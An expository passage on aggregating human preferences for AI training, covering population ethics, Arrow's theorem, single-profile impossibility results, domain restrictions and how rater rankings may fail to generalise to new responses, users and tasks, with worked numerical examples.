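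The total and average views can rank two policies differently even if both have the same expected number of people. Suppose one policy is certain to lead to 100 people with welfare 9.9 each. The other has an even chance of leading to 90 people at 12 or 110 people at 8. Both have an expected population of 100, but the first has the higher expected total (990 against 980) and the second has the higher expected average (10 against 9.9). The views disagree because, under the second policy, welfare is lower when the population is larger, as it might be if people compete for the same land.

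But the views can agree even when population sizes differ. If the larger population also has the higher average welfare, and that average is positive and above the critical level, the larger population is better on the total, average and critical-level views. *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics* suggests that, given the facts about climate change, all the theories may favour the same policy. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also argue that the theorems matter less for policy than many people assume. A developer could check whether the views agree on the available options by calculating the result under each view. If they all agree, the system does not need an answer to the question of which view is correct.

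### People who are counted and people who are affected

A choice can affect how many people will exist even when the panel of raters is fixed. If 1,000 raters compare two energy policies, the same 1,000 preferences count whichever policy wins, but the policies may lead to different numbers of people. The conditions on majorities apply to the raters, while Arrhenius's conditions apply to the outcomes they rank. Even if all 1,000 raters had the same ranking, which would make majorities consistent, that ranking would still violate one of Arrhenius's conditions.

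People who don't yet exist cannot give ratings, and some will exist only under one of the policies. Eckersley mentions a concern that pooling the preferences of existing agents may already commit developers to ethical views that count only existing people, and could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". If raters care about later generations, their rankings will reflect that concern. But a unanimous vote for the cheap energy policy would not show that it is better for anyone born after the floods begin.

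Feedback about fixed populations also cannot show a developer whether a trained model will follow the total, average or critical-level view when the population size changes. These views agree on every choice when the population is fixed at 100 people, so collecting more of this feedback would not help. Two models could match the raters perfectly in training and then give opposite advice about a policy that doubles the population.

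### Minds that could be copied

Digital minds (AI systems with welfare of their own) would make population size much easier to change. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could reproduce far faster than humans, because copying software is quick and cheap. An operator with a fixed computing budget might be able to run either 100 minds at a welfare of 10 or 10,000 minds at a welfare of 0.2, and the total and average views disagree about which is better. Parfit's reason for ignoring effects on numbers would not apply, since the operator would know the number exactly.

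It could also be unclear how many minds there are. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs may contain one mind or two, so switching on the second may leave the population unchanged or double it. Unless an analyst can count the minds, they cannot say whether the choice is a fixed-population case. Copying also makes identity unclear, because a copy might be the same person as the original or a new one. Running one mind for a thousand years instead of a thousand minds for a year would turn a question about population into one about a long life.

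These arguments are not based on measurements. Whether any AI system has welfare is an open question, and there is no accepted scale for comparing a copy's welfare with a person's. A developer could avoid later different-number choices by fixing the number of copies in advance, but choosing that number would itself be a different-number choice.

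## When observed structure justifies relying on a restriction

A developer who finds that raters' rankings fit a line may want to conclude that Arrow's theorem is no obstacle. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The theorem's contradiction needs inputs that the restriction excludes.
2. The data that the developer examined satisfy the restriction.
3. Future inputs will satisfy it too.
4. The restriction does not leave out people or options that should count.

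A restriction can satisfy some of these premises but not others. A chair who allows only two options on the ballot makes the first three premises true by design, but the fourth is false if most voters would have preferred an option left off the ballot.

### Impossibility from a single profile

Showing that some inputs cannot occur does not establish the first premise, because a contradiction may still arise on a much smaller domain, as it does on saturating domains. The smallest possible domain contains one profile. In 1967 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that Arrow's theorem was irrelevant to economists who start from one given set of preferences. Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, answered him with single-profile theorems, which derive a dictator from one sufficiently varied profile.

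Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, give a short proof for two people. Suppose that rater 1 ranks three responses ABC and rater 2 ranks them CAB. Both prefer A to B, and they disagree about the other two pairs. The group ranking has to be transitive. It must also satisfy strong Pareto, so the group prefers one response to another if at least one rater does and neither prefers the reverse. Finally, it must be neutral: if the raters split in the same way over two pairs, the group settles both pairs in the same way. The proof has two steps:

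- The group cannot rank A and C as equal. Rater 1 prefers both A and B to C, and rater 2 prefers C to both, so neutrality would make B and C equal as well. A and B would then be equal, although both raters prefer A.
- The group must therefore side with one rater about A and C. By neutrality, it sides with that rater on every pair about which the two disagree. Strong Pareto covers the remaining pairs, so that rater is a dictator.

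These two rankings are single-peaked on the line C, A, B, so single-peakedness alone does not prevent the result. The developer can prevent it by giving up neutrality and adding a fixed third ranking, ACB, as a phantom voter. The majority ranking is then ACB, so rater 1's preference prevails between A and C, and rater 2's prevails between B and C.

With three people, this much disagreement is not enough for an impossibility. In Feldman and Serrano's example, the rankings are ABCD, CABD and ACDB, majority voting returns ACBD, and nobody is a dictator. Their theorem for larger groups assumes a more varied profile and a stronger form of neutrality. A dictator in a single profile may also be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aanund Hylland's remark that such a person may just happen to be on the winning side of every issue.

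The main objection concerns neutrality. Samuelson imagined dividing 100 chocolates between two people who each always want more. If person 1 has all of them, many observers would say that giving one to person 2 improves matters. But person 1 opposes every transfer and person 2 favours it, so a neutral rule that approves the first must approve the rest, until person 2 has every chocolate.

Feldman and Serrano reply that society could treat all the divisions as equally good, and that neutrality is a property of majority voting and of any other rule that only counts who prefers what. The first reply is hard to accept, because few people think an even division is no better than giving everything to one person. The second shows why the theorems still matter to anyone who relies on counting preferences. A neutral rule must treat a 60–40 split over whether to describe a dangerous procedure the same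 way as a 60–40 split over exclamation marks. A developer who requires a larger majority for the dangerous procedure has given up neutrality for a good reason, and the single-profile theorems no longer apply.

### A precedent from the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science have argued about whether theory choice has an unrestricted domain. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by several criteria, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that there are many acceptable ways to weigh them. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) treats the criteria as voters and the theories as alternatives. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice, there is no acceptable way to combine the criteria, let alone many.

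Okasha wrote that unrestricted domain "seems unexceptionable", because a rule should work however the criteria rank the theories. One escape he considered is to compare only two theories at a time. This fits Kuhn's own examples, such as oxygen against phlogiston, but not climate science, where researchers compare many models. He also considered a fixed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which would exclude some profiles, but he doubted that such a trade-off always exists or that it would exclude the right ones.

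Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, replied that the criteria cannot rank a given set of theories in every possible order. New data may change which theory fits best, but not which is simplest. Even fit is constrained, because every straight line is a special case of a parabola, so the best straight line can never fit the data better than the best parabola.

Morreau built a small model to show how much this excludes. In the model, a theory is a set of possible worlds. A theory's fit depends on how close its worlds are to those the data allow, and its simplicity depends on the least complex world it permits. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains about 2.2 billion profiles, but the possible data in the model produce at most 511.

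Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted that unrestricted domain is the wrong condition if some criteria are fixed in this way. But he pointed out that Morreau had not shown that any rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions on the smaller domain. Okasha reported a partial answer from John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one of which has a fixed ranking. In that case such a rule exists, but any three theories include at least one pair on which a single criterion always prevails.

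Such an escape may be worth little. Suppose theory A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C. One rule always puts A first and ranks B and C by accuracy. It respects unanimity, because simplicity never ranks anything above A, and it treats each pair separately. Neither criterion is a dictator, since accuracy decides the order of B and C but cannot put either above A. The rule therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions on this domain, even if theories can tie on accuracy. But scientists who used it would prefer the simplest theory whatever the data showed. If the final ranking may not contain ties, the only other rule that satisfies these conditions always puts C last and ranks A and B by accuracy.

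Fixed rankings also give less protection when the rule is neutral, meaning that it weighs the criteria in the same way for every set of theories. Morreau's second example has 12 theories and 52 possible sets of data. Simplicity still ranks the theories in only one way. But every possible combination of a simplicity ranking and a fit ranking of three items occurs for some three of the theories under some data. Morreau calls such a domain rich, and proves that any neutral rule on it that satisfies weak Pareto has a dictator. He leaves open whether the theories of any real science are varied enough to make a domain rich. He also doubts that neutrality is right across all of science, because the relative importance of fit and simplicity may differ between ecology and physics, though he expects scientists to treat similar cases alike.

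This second result is closer to an AI developer's position. Raters may be able to rank the responses to one prompt in only a few ways, but the developer applies the same procedure to thousands of prompts, and almost any pattern of disagreement may occur on some of them. Checking prompts one at a time could therefore miss the variety that matters for a neutral procedure. The theorem does not apply to standard reward learning when it follows the Borda count, because the Borda count violates independence and so is not neutral in this sense.

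Okasha preferred to escape the impossibility by using more information than rankings contain. A Bayesian multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability it gives the data, and ranks the theories by the product. This needs no domain restriction, because the inputs are comparable numbers. Raters could similarly grade responses on a shared scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades when the number of people is odd. If people may have very different standards for awarding the same grade, a closely related impossibility applies. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) describes it as still debated whether comparing theory choice with voting leads to Arrow's result.

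### From tested responses to new ones

The second premise is about existing data, and most preference datasets contain too few comparisons to test it. Even a dataset with full rankings covers only a small number of responses, and the number of ways in which a condition can fail grows quickly. Value restriction has to hold for every set of three responses:

| Responses | Sets of three | Average number of failures if 1% of sets fail |
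|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 120 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 196 |

Suppose a developer tests 300 randomly chosen sets of three responses from a pool of 50 and finds no failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows that fewer than about 1% of all such sets fail, which still allows nearly 200 failures.

Despite these figures, a large set of responses can satisfy the condition. If every rater judges only by length and has single-peaked preferences over it, the failure rate is zero for any number of responses. Under the Luce model, by contrast, a cycle becomes almost certain as responses are added. A developer therefore needs evidence of why the rankings fit, as well as a count of how many do. If raters' written reasons mention little besides length, that is evidence that new responses will fit the same line.

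Training makes the third premise harder to satisfy because it searches for high-scoring responses outside the sample. People may never have compared these responses, and some may combine features that appeared only separately in the original data.

Suppose that three raters compare short (S), medium (M) and long (L) answers, and training then produces a long answer that opens with a short summary (N):

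| | Before training | With the new response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | S M L | S N M L |
| Rater 2 | M L S | M L N S |
| Rater 3 | L M S | L N M S |

The original rankings of S, M and L are single-peaked, and M beats both alternatives. Those rankings stay the same when N is added. Rater 1 is happy to read only N's summary, while rater 2 finds it repetitive. The majority preferences now form a cycle: M beats L, L beats N and N beats M, each by two to one. All three beat S. The developer's test was correct for the responses in the sample, but it could not reveal this cycle.

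A developer could repeat the test by asking raters to compare responses from the partly trained model. This costs more, but it covers the responses that training favours. Not every violation matters, because if one response beats all the others, a cycle among the rest does not affect which response is best.

An and Du describe a similar gap between tested and untested inputs in auctions designed by neural networks. Developers train these networks so that bidders gain little from misreporting what an item is worth to them, and estimate the possible gain by searching for profitable misreports. A weak search underestimates the gain, so a mechanism can look trustworthy in training and fail against a better search. An and Du also warn that such guarantees can break when the inputs change. This evidence is about auctions, not language models, but in both cases a claim about a whole domain rests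 on a search through part of it.

### New users and new tasks

New users can hold rankings that no rater held. If none of 100 randomly chosen raters ranks a partial answer best, we can say with 95% confidence only that at most 3% of the population does, which could still be 30,000 of a million users. If they do, the original restriction fails, though majorities may still be consistent.

Larger majorities can withstand more change in the user population. If 60% of current users prefer A to B, A keeps its majority until new users make up one-sixth of the total, even if every new user prefers B. If only 52% of current users prefer A, the same kind of change eliminates its majority once new users make up about 4%. As long as the options stay the same, a majority ranking with wide margins is therefore safer to rely on than one with narrow margins, even if the preferences behind the narrow margins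 fit a line perfectly.

New tasks are a larger change, because they bring new responses and new reasons for preferring them. A rater who judges summaries by length may judge medical advice by caution. The procedure for benchmarks checks stability by resampling old scores, which does not show what will happen on a task that the benchmark omits.

Even a developer who expects no change has reason to consider other profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Serge Kolm's suggestion that justifying a procedure requires asking what it would have done if people's preferences had been different. It also notes that analysts need a range of inputs to see whether errors in the data would alter the result.

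### Restrictions by design

A developer can also make a restriction hold by changing the task, the options or the people. Suppose that 100 raters compare three ways to answer health questions: a detailed answer (D), a brief one (B) and advice to see a doctor (V). Forty rank them DBV, 35 rank them BVD and 25 rank them VDB. D beats B by 65 to 35, B beats V by 75 to 25, and V beats D by 60 to 40, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

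Assume that the 25 raters who put V first are worried only about urgent symptoms, and would otherwise have the ranking DBV. Four changes then remove the cycle:

| Change | Result | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude questions about urgent symptoms | D beats B and V by 65 to 35 | Any help with those questions |
| Offer only D and B | D wins by 65 to 35 | V, which 60 raters prefer to D |
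| Train a separate model for each group | Each group gets its first choice | A common standard for everyone |
| Leave out the 25 raters who rank V first | D beats B and V by 40 to 35 | The views of a quarter of the raters |

Narrowing the task lets the developer keep every rater and every option, but people with urgent questions have to find help elsewhere. The developer must also be able to recognise these questions, since otherwise the model will answer some of them in a way the raters did not approve for urgent questions.

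Offering fewer options gives power to whoever chooses which ones to offer. If the developer removes D instead of V, B wins, and if the developer removes B, V wins. Each vote is consistent, so the results don't show that a different choice of options would have changed the winner.

Separate models for different groups of users suit disagreements about taste, such as how formal an answer should be, but are less suitable when other people bear the consequences. A parent who asks about a child's symptoms may belong to the group that wants a detailed answer, but the answer also affects the child. The developer must also identify a user's group before the model answers, and people within a group may still disagree in ways that create a cycle.

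Selecting raters is the easiest change to mistake for quality control. A developer may assume that raters whose rankings do not fit the others were careless, and remove them. In this example, the remaining 75 raters agree well enough to produce a consistent ranking with D first, although 60 of the original 100 prefer V to D. If the developer had instead removed the 40 raters who rank D first, B would have won. Checking whether raters contradict themselves when they see the same responses again is a safer test of carelessness, because it does not depend on what they prefer.

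### When a specified use is a legitimate domain

A rule need not work for every imaginable input, as Arrow acknowledged with his example of the pie. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters does not need a rule for ranking poems. If clinicians judge the summaries mainly by length, and the hospital's software accepts only discharge letters, the hospital has good reason to expect future rankings to fit the same line.

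The defence is strongest when the purpose of the system determines the exclusions. The hospital can leave out raters who do not read discharge letters, but that argument does not justify leaving out a clinician who reads them every day and prefers both very short and very long summaries to medium-length ones. The rule will have to handle that clinician's ranking, even if it violates the theorem's assumptions.

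A general-purpose assistant has no comparable limit, because its users decide what to ask. Its developer can still defend a restriction for one function, such as summarising, but the evidence for that function does not extend to the whole model. Even the hospital has to decide whose preferences count, because patients also read discharge letters and some may want a plain explanation that clinicians consider unnecessary. If the summaries go to patients, a line that fits only the clinicians' rankings does not satisfy the fourth premise.
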